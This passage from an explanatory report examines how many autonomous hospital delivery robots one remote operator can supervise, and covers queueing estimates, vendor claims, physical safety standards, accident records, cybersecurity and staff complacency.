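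Crandall et al. measured neglect time by having 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while arithmetic problems or a second robot repeatedly diverted their attention. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following a list of waypoints still progressed at about 40% of its full rate. Robots that needed steering, or took one instruction at a time, had almost stopped.

The researchers then used measurements of this kind to predict how quickly other people would find nine targets with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people with the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted, because they spread the robots out and ignored any with no target nearby. A hospital can't use that strategy, because every robot it ignored would be carrying something a ward had ordered.

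In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested how much the surroundings matter. Eight people raced each other for prize money, each with 18 simulated robots. When the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles, each person kept an average of 5.1 moving in a cluttered maze and 9.1 in a more open one. When the robots stopped at the first obstacle, the average was fewer than two in either maze. A supplier's fan-out figure from a tidy warehouse is therefore a poor guide to how many robots one person could look after in a crowded ward.

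Olsen and Wood also found that neglect times measured in advance were too long. They had measured them by leaving each robot alone until it got stuck, but users stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get around it.

Fan-out is also lower than the formula predicts when robots handle objects. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects through clutter. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time instead of 100. But planning took slightly longer, fewer attempts succeeded, and the software spent 15 seconds on average waiting for the person.

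Researchers still use the formula to plan trials. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a display for supervising inspection drones, used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took the operator 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to work out what was happening.

### Waiting for a person

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time vehicles spend waiting. Twelve people, most of them serving or trainee military officers, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

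Participants took 82 seconds on average to give a drone a solution once they had turned to it. Waits in a queue behind another drone averaged 35 seconds. Waits for the participant to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore changed the formula to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

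This lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Another version suggested ways to avoid busy periods, which backfired because participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

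On-call supervision should shorten the longest of these waits, because the robot reports its own problem. But it can't report a failure it doesn't detect, and a tired operator may still miss a call.

### The invented fleet at larger sizes

Each robot in the invented fleet makes 6 deliveries an hour and calls for help on 3% of them, or once every 333 minutes of work. If the average call takes 4 minutes to resolve, the original formula gives

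333 ÷ 4 + 1 = 84 robots

An operator could look after 84 robots only if they worked every minute of the shift and each call came just as the previous one ended. Real calls come at irregular times. Some arrive while the operator is busy, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to handle them.

Queueing theory gives a better estimate. In the simplest model, one operator answers calls that arrive at random. The length of the calls also varies at random around the 4-minute average, so most are short and a few are long. If b is the share of the operator's time that calls take up, the average wait before the operator starts on a call is

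wait = 4 minutes × b ÷ (1 − b)

Fifty robots make 9 calls an hour, which take the operator 36 minutes to handle, so b is 0.6 and the average wait is 6 minutes. Eighty robots make 14.4 calls an hour, so b is 0.96 and the average wait is 96 minutes. A 60% larger fleet makes the wait 16 times as long because the operator has only 2.4 spare minutes an hour to catch up, instead of 24.

The second figure is too high. A stopped robot makes no deliveries and so no new calls, but the simple model assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are waiting. Allowing for this cuts the average wait with 80 robots to about 22 minutes. But the queue is shorter only because the robots are doing less work, with five or six of them out of action at any time.

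| Robots | Calls an hour | Share of one operator's time | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, finite fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 12% | Half a minute | Half a minute |
| 30 | 5.4 | 36% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 9.0 | 60% | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 10.8 | 72% | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80 | 14.4 | 96% | 96 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 84 | 15.1 | 101% | Grows without limit | 27 minutes |

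The calls per hour and the operator's share in the table assume that no robot is standing idle.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the invented fleet, an operator would be busy 70% of the time with 58 robots. Even at that level, some calls would wait much longer than the average, which matters for medicines. In the simple model, about 13% of calls wait more than 15 minutes with 50 robots, but only about 3% do with 30. A hospital that wants nearly every call answered within 15 minutes should therefore give one operator about 30 robots, roughly a third of the formula's maximum.

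Adding a second operator helps far more than the formula implies. When two people share the calls from 80 robots, the average wait falls to just over a minute. Sharing calls also works better than dividing the fleet. If two operators each had their own 50 robots, the average wait would be 6 minutes. It would drop to a little over 2 minutes if both answered calls from all 100, because one would often be free while the other was busy.

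*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one person looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on which of four handling tasks the robots were learning. The paper projected these figures from a single robot, and it states that such averages do not show the maximum number of simultaneous alerts or the longest waiting times.

### When calls come together

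The calculations so far treat calls as independent, but in a hospital one fault can stop many robots. Suppose a lift breaks down and 10 of 50 robots call at once. If the operator takes the calls one by one, the last robot waits 36 minutes. Meanwhile, routine calls from the other 40 robots take up about 48% of the operator's time, and that share rises as the stopped robots return to work. Clearing the backlog therefore takes roughly 80 to 90 minutes.

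The fleet manager should therefore combine calls with the same cause. The operator could then send all ten robots to another lift with one command. If there is no other lift, the operator needs a list of the loads on board, sorted by deadline, so that porters can collect the medicines first and leave the linen.

A network fault is harder to handle because the remote operator loses the robots' signals, the camera pictures and the controls. Only people in the building can help, so the hospital needs a plan for finding every robot on foot and enough staff on each shift to carry it out.

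A support desk that serves several hospitals has a similar weakness. Sharing operators works well when problems at different sites are unrelated, but a faulty software update could bring calls from every site in the same hour. A hospital that buys remote support should ask how many other customers use the desk and who gets help first in an emergency.

### What remote operators see and do

The invented fleet's current ten robots make 36 calls a day, which take 2 hours and 24 minutes in total to resolve. The calls are spread over 20 hours, so staffing a dedicated desk would take two and a half eight-hour shifts, for less than a third of one shift's work. It makes more sense to add the calls to the porters' desk or pay the supplier to answer them.

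Warehouses already use remote support on a large scale. Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* describes the service of Plus One Robotics, whose software guides robot arms that pick parcels. When the software's confidence score for its next pick is too low, it alerts a remote operator, who looks at the robot's camera image and chooses a parcel. This usually takes about six seconds, and the service runs day and night.

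*A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a Plus One Robotics employee's account, shows how limited the operator's choices are. One screen shows a picture of an empty tote, and the operator clicks "Empty" so that the robot moves on to the next one. A second screen shows live video of the arm, which the operator doesn't steer.

If every call from the hospital's robots took six seconds instead of four minutes, the fan-out formula would give more than 3,300 robots per operator instead of 84. But a mobile manipulator's problems are rarely simple enough to fix in six seconds, because an operator may need to look around, move the base and try another grip. Some calls also need a person on the spot. For example, 27 of the fleet's 36 daily calls might take a remote operator 2 minutes each, while the other 9 take a porter 10 minutes each. The average would still be 4 minutes, but remote operators couldn't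 handle the nine porter calls alone.

Network delay also limits what an operator can safely do. A robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre during a half-second delay, and further while the operator reacts. The delay makes it harder to steer an arm past a drip stand, but not to choose a bag from a picture. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a delayed connection has much the same effect as neglect, so robots that tolerate one tend to tolerate the other. The operator should set a destination or choose a grip and leave the movement to the robot.

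In a hospital, a remote operator could see patients, visitors and names through the robot's cameras. To limit this, the robot can send still pictures of the load and the locker first, and turn on live video only if the operator needs it to move the robot safely. A light on the robot can show when somebody is watching. Blurring faces also helps, but not in the view the operator uses for driving, because a blurred figure near the arm is harder to judge. The hospital should also record who opened each video feed and why.

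At night, remote help is usually easier to arrange than help in the building. Operators in another time zone can staff a shared desk, but the hospital's only porter on duty may be moving a patient when a robot drops a box. Before letting the fleet carry medicines at night, the hospital should time how long it takes someone to reach a stopped robot on the most distant ward. If that takes 40 minutes, the robots can carry linen overnight while people take the urgent medicines.

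### What companies report

A Plus One employee claims to control "20 or more robots" at once. An announcement on the website of Port San Antonio (2020), the business park where the company is based, puts the figure at "dozens of robots". Both are company claims, and neither comes with data on how often each robot calls for help or how long it waits.

A ratio of robots to people means little without those details. If each call for help takes six seconds, 20 arms that each call every 171 seconds would keep an operator busy 70% of the time. Plus One's chief executive gives 25 picks a minute as the minimum speed for parcel work, and at that speed each arm would call about once every 71 picks. One person could therefore cover 20 robots that each need help hundreds of times a day.

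Makers of pavement delivery robots publish other measures. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a research page for investors, repeats claims by Starship, Serve and Coco. The table compares these claims with what is known about Plus One and Loki Robotics, the maker of cleaning robots that Epoch AI reviewed.

| Company | What it claims | What a buyer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
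| Plus One, parcel-picking arms | 20 or more robots per operator | Calls per robot and waiting times |
| Loki, cleaning robots | Many unusual situations needed remote steering | The share of working time and the number of operators |
| Starship, delivery robots | The fleet drives itself more than 99% of the time | Whether operators also watch during that time |
| Serve, delivery robots | A target of under 5% of miles driven remotely | The current share, measured in time |
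| Coco, delivery robots | An operator can take control in under 300 milliseconds | How often this happens and for how long |

If Starship's operators paid attention to a robot only when it wasn't driving itself, they would spend at most 1% of the time on each one, and the formula would give a fan-out of at least 100. Serve's target would give at least 20 if the share of miles driven by people equalled the share of time they spent driving. But a person steering through a difficult crossing probably drives more slowly than the software does on an open pavement, so 5% of the miles could take much more than 5% of the time. Neither result shows the company's actual staffing. Coco's 300 milliseconds is the time needed to hand over control once an operator is free.

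The companies have a strong financial reason to raise these ratios. Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability* notes that if every vehicle needs its own operator, labour costs about as much as it would without the robot. A hospital's contract should therefore specify a response time, such as 95% of calls answered within five minutes, instead of a number of robots per operator. The supplier can then staff the desk however it likes, as long as it meets that limit.

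The highest ratio comes from military research. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes how one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots. ZME Science reports that the operator was briefly overloaded at times but managed overall. The robots worked as a swarm, so the operator could direct groups of them towards a shared goal. Someone supervising hospital robots on separate errands can't direct them in groups, because each call concerns a different load, place and deadline.

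### Whether a person must always be available

Erik Nieves, chief executive of Plus One, doesn't believe a warehouse can run for long without people. He told Robotics 24/7 that even if a robot had learned every product in the building, full autonomy would last "about two days", until a new package or promotional wrapping arrived. He also thinks robots shouldn't solve every problem themselves. If a box bursts, a robot arm might put each loose item on the conveyor and jam the sorting machine.

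Nieves sells human supervision, so he benefits if it stays necessary. But he also expects better software to reduce the number of calls, which would let each operator cover more robots. Sankaet Pathak, the head of the humanoid robot company Foundation, similarly argues in Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* that a person has to step in when the robot's model makes a wrong prediction. Foundation also uses these interventions as training data, which helps reduce the need for operators to step in.

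Other developers claim that their robots already work without help. Dyna Robotics reported no interventions in its 24-hour napkin-folding run, and Cobot promises a robot that finds and does its own work without a dispatcher. These companies have just as much to gain from their claims. A hospital can also learn little from a one-day run about how much help a robot would need over a year.

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell robots or supervision services, reviewed stronger examples. Thousands of autonomous trucks work in remote mines with minimal human oversight. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where a signal delay of several minutes made live control impossible. Robots can do useful work with nobody ready to take over, but NASA could accept losing the helicopter, and mines can keep people away from the trucks.

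Public places are harder for robots to handle. Epoch AI notes that delivery robots on pavements sometimes get stuck, occasionally in the middle of a road. Hospital robots are likely to have the same problem as long as patients, beds and equipment keep moving around.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an operator's workload can shrink greatly while someone still has to be available. Suppose better software cuts calls from the hypothetical fleet from 3% of deliveries to 0.3%. The formula would then allow 834 robots per operator. But the hospital's ten robots would still call for help 3.6 times a day, at unpredictable times, and a missed dose would be as serious as before.

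The remaining calls may also be harder, since developers will probably automate the easy ones first. If the average call took 20 minutes instead of 4, the formula would give 167 robots per person instead of 834. That would still save a large supplier a lot of staff. A hospital with ten robots saves by sharing a remote desk and letting porters do other work between calls, but somebody on every shift still has to know how to free a robot and recover its load.

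## Protecting people near a robot that nobody is watching

A remote operator can free a stuck robot, but a hospital can't rely on her to stop a moving one before it hits somebody. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, the video reaches her half a second late and she takes a second to react. The robot travels 2.25 metres before it begins to brake, so it hits a visitor who steps out of a side room two metres ahead. The delay is longer under on-call supervision, because nobody is watching the screen until the robot sends an alert.

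Safety functions therefore have to protect people without anyone's help. The task software can request a movement, but a separate safety controller can stop the robot regardless. This lets engineers show that the robot will stop for a person without predicting everything the neural network moving its arm might do.

### From the scanner to the brakes

Most autonomous mobile robots detect people with a safety laser scanner. It sweeps an infrared beam across a flat plane a little above the floor and times the reflections to measure distance. Engineers define a protective field, an area around the robot in which any object triggers a stop. A larger warning field makes the robot slow down first. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, because it reacts the same way to a leg, a trolley or a dropped pillow. This makes it dependable but also causes needless stops.

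The scanner's field has to grow as the robot speeds up and bend as it turns. In a narrow corridor, it must also shrink at the sides so that the robot doesn't stop for the walls. The scanner's main weakness is that it only senses in a flat plane. It picks up ankles and bed wheels, but it can miss the overhanging edge of a table or somebody leaning over the robot.

A robot must also be able to stop once it detects someone, so even a perfect scanner is little use on a robot with worn brakes. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless trucks, has separate clauses on brakes, overspeed detection, emergency stops and detecting people in the truck's path (ISO, 2023).

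### How much room a robot needs to stop

A robot's stopping distance is

s = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the time its safety system takes to react, and a is its deceleration when braking. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the robot travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, or 1.2 metres in total.

That is enough only if the person stands still. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, a speed engineers commonly assume, covers 2.08 metres in that time. With a margin of 0.2 metres for measurement errors, the protective field has to reach almost 3.5 metres ahead.

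| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person walks | Margin | Field needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 1.01 m | 0.2 m | 1.45 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.63 m | 1.55 m | 0.2 m | 2.38 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.20 m | 2.08 m | 0.2 m | 3.48 m |

On a busy ward, a 3.5-metre field would rarely be empty, so a robot at full speed would keep stopping. Speed limits are therefore safety functions too. Slowing to 0.5 m/s more than halves the field, and it is the only real protection at a blind corner, where the scanner can't detect a person until they step out. If a visitor appears half a metre ahead and freezes, the robot stops in time at 0.5 m/s but not at 1.5 m/s.

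Engineers do a similar calculation for robot arms, called "speed and separation monitoring", so that the robot stops before a person can reach it, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains. Factories usually do this with a light curtain, a row of beams around the work area that stops the arm when somebody crosses it. If sensors track the person's position continuously, some methods let the arm keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away. On a ward, beds and curtains would often hide people from those sensors.

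Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the usual safety calculation assumes people move at a constant speed, which causes unnecessary stops. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would remain if the robot had to stop. Of the two versions they compared, the one that adjusted the arm's speed and limited its detours strayed 63% less from the planned path on average. This is promising for crowded places, since people can more easily avoid an arm that slows down than one that swerves. But a hospital would first need sensors that can reliably measure people's acceleration from a moving robot.

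### Force limits and emergency stops

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. It suits a light arm much better than a loaded base. If a robot hits something that doesn't move, the average force is roughly

F = m × v² ÷ (2 × d)

where m is the moving mass and d is the distance over which padding or flesh gives way. A 200 kg base with 5 centimetres of padding would hit with about 4,500 newtons at 1.5 m/s, as much as the weight of 460 kg. At 0.5 m/s the force would be 500 newtons. For an arm with 5 kg of moving mass, travelling at 0.25 m/s and stopping within a centimetre, it would be only about 16 newtons. The base therefore has to avoid people, while the arm can be allowed an occasional light touch.

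Safety also depends on the whole job, including what the arm is holding. An arm that is harmless when empty can still injure somebody if it is carrying scissors or hot soup. For this reason, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

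An emergency stop button works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button in time, so it is a backup. It should be within reach of a person in a wheelchair or on the floor. Staff can also carry a wireless button. Control Engineering's *Mobile robots are getting smarter and going new places* describes one from Fort Robotics. The robot should stop if it loses the wireless button's signal, because otherwise a flat battery could disable the button without anyone knowing.

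### What a performance level promises

ISO 13849-1, a general standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level a is the lowest and e the highest. At level d, the probability is between one in ten million and one in a million. At level b, it is between three and ten in a million.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for all robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition keeps that level for most robots but accepts level b for a new Class I. To qualify, an arm must weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Two robots certified to the same standard may now have safety functions of very different reliability, so a buyer should check the class.

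The invented fleet's ten robots together work 73,000 hours a year. If a safety function only just met level d, it would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about once in 14 years. At the bottom of level b, it would fail about once every 16 months. The function then wouldn't work when needed, but the failure could injure someone only if they were in the robot's way before anyone found the fault. The fleet's deliveries fail silently 876 times a year, which is 12,000 times as often as a safety function at the limit of level d, so a site shouldn't rely on the task software to protect bystanders.

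However, a performance level doesn't show that engineers chose the right settings. If they set the protective field to 1.2 metres when it should be 3.5, a level d scanner that works correctly will still stop the robot too late. The hospital should ask the installer for the calculation behind each field and have somebody test the field on the ward with a dummy.

### Which standard covers which robot

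Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) reviewed safety standards in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* and found none that was both specific to mobile robots and applicable across different settings. Standards bodies have published a good deal since then, but their standards still don't cover hospital wards.

| Standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | On a ward open to visitors |
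|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots that carry loads | 2023 edition in force; revision in draft | Doesn't apply |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, alone or in fleets | Three parts, from 2020, 2023 and 2026 | Meant for people with training |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robot arms and their installation | 2025 edition in force | Doesn't apply |
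| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft of a new edition awaiting approval in June 2026; replaces the 2014 edition | Closest fit, but not for medical devices |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need power to keep their balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Won't apply |

ISO 3691-4 could apply to a delivery robot, since ISO lists the autonomous mobile robot among its examples, but it excludes the hazards of trucks meant for public zones and refers readers to ISO 13482 for those. The draft revision limits its scope more explicitly. According to DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, the draft applies only where people have had specific training or instruction, or are aware of the trucks. It also excludes the trucks' supervisory function and any behaviour that changes by itself, such as that of artificial intelligence.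 Public comment on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026).

The American standard R15.08 has three parts, which cover the maker, the installer and the user. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, explains that the standard uses "industrial" broadly, to include laboratories and warehouses. A hospital could therefore reasonably use it for a basement corridor that only porters enter. Part 3, which the trade association A3 (2026) published in April, is the most useful for a site manager. It covers the user's risk assessment and how to handle changes to the robots or their surroundings, such as a new type of bed that the scanner can't properly detect.

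ISO 10218 covers robot arms. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare, places open to the public, and the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) doesn't apply where the public or people of all ages have access. The United States adopted both parts as R15.06 in September 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025).

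The remaining standard is ISO 13482. According to ISO's summary, the new edition covers commercial service robots and the conditions for physical contact with people, but not industrial or medical uses. An earlier draft (ISO, 2024) has clauses on carried loads, collisions, robots that use lifts, and people's awareness of robots. The standard probably covers a robot that carries linen on a ward. Whether a robot that handles medicines counts as a medical device is a legal question, and the maker should answer it in writing before the hospital buys the robot.

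Standards still in preparation won't close the gap. ISO is also working on ISO 26058-1, a general standard for industrial mobile robots, which was a working draft in June 2026. Like ISO 25785-1, it covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

### Moving arms, changing loads and untrained people

For a mobile manipulator, the hardest case is an arm that moves while the base drives. If the base travels at 1 m/s and the arm reaches forward at 0.5 m/s, the hand approaches a bystander at 1.5 m/s, even though neither part exceeds its own limit. The hand may also be half a metre ahead of the base at chest height, where the scanner can't detect a person in its path. Engineers who test the base and the arm separately could miss both problems. The 2023 part of R15.08 at least treats the robot as a whole, because it classifies mobile robots by their attachments, starting with Type A,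 which has none (ANSI, 2023).

The easiest solution is to fold the arm before the robot drives. A safety function called a monitored standstill can check that the arm stays still while its motors remain on. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the new functions in ISO 10218. If folding and unfolding take 20 seconds on each ten-minute delivery, the fleet loses about 3% of its working time, which is worth it for the added safety in a hospital.

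A heavy load can lengthen a robot's stopping distance. If a full linen cage reduces braking from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 1.58 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s instead of 1.2. It would still be moving at almost 0.9 m/s where an empty robot would have stopped. A tall load can also tip, and a wide one can stick out past the scanner's protective field. Installers should set the protective field for the heaviest and widest permitted load, or have the robot weigh its load and limit its speed accordingly.

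Patients and visitors are the biggest gap in protection, because a hospital can't train them. A child may run at the robot much faster than 1.6 m/s, a confused patient may grab its arm, and somebody with a walking frame may not be able to step aside. A footnote in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 warns designers to consider whether another standard's data on people's approach speeds suit elderly people and children. The draft leaves that judgement to designers, so a hospital should ask its supplier which walking speeds and body sizes they assumed.

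The hospital also has to assess the risks of its own building. Belzile and colleagues developed a method for construction sites, and the hospital can use it almost unchanged. For each hazard, the assessor considers how bad the injury could be, how often and how long people face the danger, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could avoid it.

At a blind corner outside a lift, robots may pass hundreds of times a day, and an elderly visitor would have little time to step aside and could break a hip in a fall. Those are good reasons to lower the speed limit there to 0.5 m/s and put up a mirror. Belzile and colleagues insist on repeating the risk assessment after each change, because a remedy can create a new danger. For example, a loud warning tone at the corner might startle the person it is meant to protect.

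### When stopping is dangerous

Safety functions protect people by stopping the robot, which is usually safe in an open corridor. But a robot that stops in a fire doorway can keep the door from closing, and one that stops outside an operating theatre can hold up a patient. The waiting places described earlier don't solve this, because a protective stop happens wherever the robot is. The route software should let the robot enter a doorway or lift only when there is room for it on the far side. Staff also need a way to release the brakes and push it clear, and they should practise this with a loaded robot.

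If a robot's arm sags when its power is cut, stopping the robot could drop a heavy box on somebody's foot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore requires the arm to hold a safe position during a power failure, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard also explicitly addresses gravity and stored energy. But an arm that holds its position can keep a person pinned against a wall, so ward staff should know how to move it by hand without waiting for the supplier.

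Cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs is itself dangerous. The draft of ISO 3691-4 covers only machines with at least three wheels that stay stable without power. ISO describes ISO 25785-1 as a standard for robots, with legs or wheels, that could become unstable without power. No existing standard addresses these machines at work, according to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, the British standards body.

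If a balancing robot 1.7 metres tall falls, it can hit somebody up to 1.7 metres away in any direction. It could be designed to crouch before its motors switch off, but crouching takes time, and emergency stops are meant for situations where there is no time to wait. A robot with four wheels and a low centre of gravity avoids this problem. Until balancing robots have a finished standard and a record of safe use, hospitals have little reason to accept them near patients.

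### Keeping people out or sharing the space

Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan avoids most of these difficulties because nobody is near it while it works. The warehouse is full of people, but the arm doesn't have to slow down for them, and Epoch AI reports that it handles each item at close to human speed. This separation is practical because Vulcan barely moves, whereas an arm that visits 20 wards can't be kept behind a fence.

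Keeping people out also moves some of the danger to those who have to go in. When Vulcan signals for help, the worker who clears the jam may be within reach of a machine designed to work alone. The arm must be unable to start again until that person has left. In a shared space, by contrast, the robot has to operate around people all day and will keep slowing down or stopping for them.

A hospital can combine the two approaches. In the pharmacy, the arm can load boxes in a closed room that staff enter only after it has stopped. In the corridors, the robot drives slowly with its arm folded. On the ward, it unloads in an alcove and moves its arm only while nobody is inside the protective field. If each ward already has a small room for its medicine locker, the unloading area may need little more than a door sensor. This arrangement would separate people from the moving arm for nearly all of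 its work.

### What accident records show

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, mostly severed fingers or broken bones in the head and trunk. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. This suggests that a site should pay particular attention to how a mobile robot's base moves near people's feet, even if its arm looks more dangerous.

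Deaths are rarer. A researcher at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, found 41 robot-related worker deaths between 1992 and 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. A robot struck the worker in 78% of cases, often during maintenance, and 83% of cases involved stationary robots. Technicians and anyone who frees a jammed robot therefore need protection as much as passers-by do.

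*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* also covers less serious injuries. About 75% of the injuries occurred in manufacturing and 15% in services, and the claims cost more than $8.3 million in total. Robot arms used for collaborative work in a shared space were involved in 75.7% of the claims. This doesn't establish that sharing a space is more dangerous than separation, because the figure doesn't account for how many people worked in each way.

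Records from South Korea have a similar limitation. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers used 89% of the country's industrial robots, so their large share of the accidents mostly reflects where the robots were. The count includes only operators, so a customer knocked over by a robot in a shop wouldn't appear in it.

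None of these figures gives an injury rate per hour of robot work or shows whether anybody was supervising the robot at the time, so they can't settle whether an unwatched robot is more dangerous than a watched one. All four come from records of worker injuries, which leave out patients and visitors. Relevant cases are also hard to find. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes investigators in Washington State searching injury records by keyword and says that a standard way of classifying robot injuries would help.

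Court filings can describe a single accident in much more detail, but they exist only if somebody sues, and each side presents the facts that help its case. A private settlement may leave no public finding about the cause. Near misses rarely reach a court or regulator, so the best record of them is usually the site's own.

A clean record at one hospital proves little about the risk of serious injury. If the invented fleet runs for a year, or 73,000 hours, without a serious injury, the rule of three only rules out a rate above about three a year. The hospital will learn more from frequent events. It should log the time and place of every protective stop, emergency stop and touch, and ask staff to report falls and close calls that the robot didn't detect. If a tenth of all protective stops happen at one corner, the facilities team can change that corner before anybody gets hurt.

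### Safe movements and the wrong drug

A robot can meet every requirement described so far and still harm a patient. Suppose it delivers morphine to a locker meant for antibiotics, after stopping for everyone in the corridor, keeping to its speed limits and touching nobody. Its safety functions worked correctly, but they only control movement and have no information about prescriptions.

A safety certificate is therefore no evidence that staff can stop checking deliveries. The hospital needs to approve the robot's movements based on the calculations and tests in this section, and separately approve its tasks based on the checked deliveries described earlier. A supplier can't answer a buyer's question about wrong deliveries by citing a performance level.

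### Protecting the robots from attack

Someone could also send a robot to the wrong place on purpose. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about weaknesses in the server software that manages Aethon's TUG hospital robots. The weaknesses could have let an attacker interfere with the robots or obtain information without permission. Aethon fixed them in a software update, and the agency advised installing it and keeping such systems off the public internet and behind a firewall.

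The connections that an attacker might use also let the supplier support the hospital's robots. Control Engineering reports that Aethon guided its 800 TUGs and updated their software remotely from a command centre. A company executive said the centre could deal with 97% of problems without anyone on site. Disconnecting the robots would end that support, so a hospital has to control the connection. It can put the robots on their own network, allow access only to named people with strong authentication, and log each remote session. The contract should state how quickly the supplier must fix a newly discovered weakness.

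Standards have only recently begun to address cybersecurity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 didn't mention it. The 2025 edition requires makers to assess the threats to a robot and, where an attack could endanger people, to add protections such as user authentication and encryption. It also sets rules for changing safety settings, including checksums, short codes that reveal whether somebody has altered a value. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has new clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, but the draft of ISO 3691-4 excludes protection against corruption.

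The most important defence is to isolate the safety controller from the hospital's network. An intruder who takes over the fleet manager could still send all ten robots to the wrong ward, but couldn't shorten their protective fields or raise their speed limits. Changing those settings should require a technician to stand beside the robot with a physical key, and someone should retest the stopping distance before the robot goes back to work.

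## What staff around the robot notice, miss and have to do

Runtime monitors miss some failures, and safety functions don't check what the robot delivers. A hospital that lets its robots work alone therefore relies on nurses, porters and kitchen staff to notice the remaining problems, usually while doing other work. The same people load the robots, move trolleys out of their way and free them when they get stuck. Suppliers who advertise hours saved seldom say whether they have subtracted the time this takes.

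### Why people stop checking

Suppose a nurse receives ten deliveries a shift from the invented fleet. At 2 silent failures per 1,000 deliveries, she gets a failed one about every 50 shifts. If she checks every box, she finds nothing wrong in 499 out of 500. Skipping the checks saves her time every day but causes trouble perhaps four times a year.

Psychologists call this lapse in checking "complacency". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Nurses work under these conditions on a normal shift, so complacency in this sense does not imply laziness.

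A related error is automation bias, in which people act on wrong advice from a machine. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect complacency with missing advice and automation bias with incorrect advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. A hospital robot can cause both. If it parks without reporting a fault, nobody gets a warning. If the log shows "delivered" for a box that fell behind the locker, the log gives the nurse a reason not to look for it.

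Asking staff to concentrate harder has a limit. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore needed automatic alarms, but she asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. Plants traditionally made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A nurse can likewise press "received" without noticing what they are confirming.

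Bainbridge also pointed out that people who monitor a machine need to know what it should be doing. A porter who passes a robot at a medicine locker can see whether it is blocking the corridor, but he can't tell whether it is at the right locker unless he knows where it was sent.

### Why people then intervene badly

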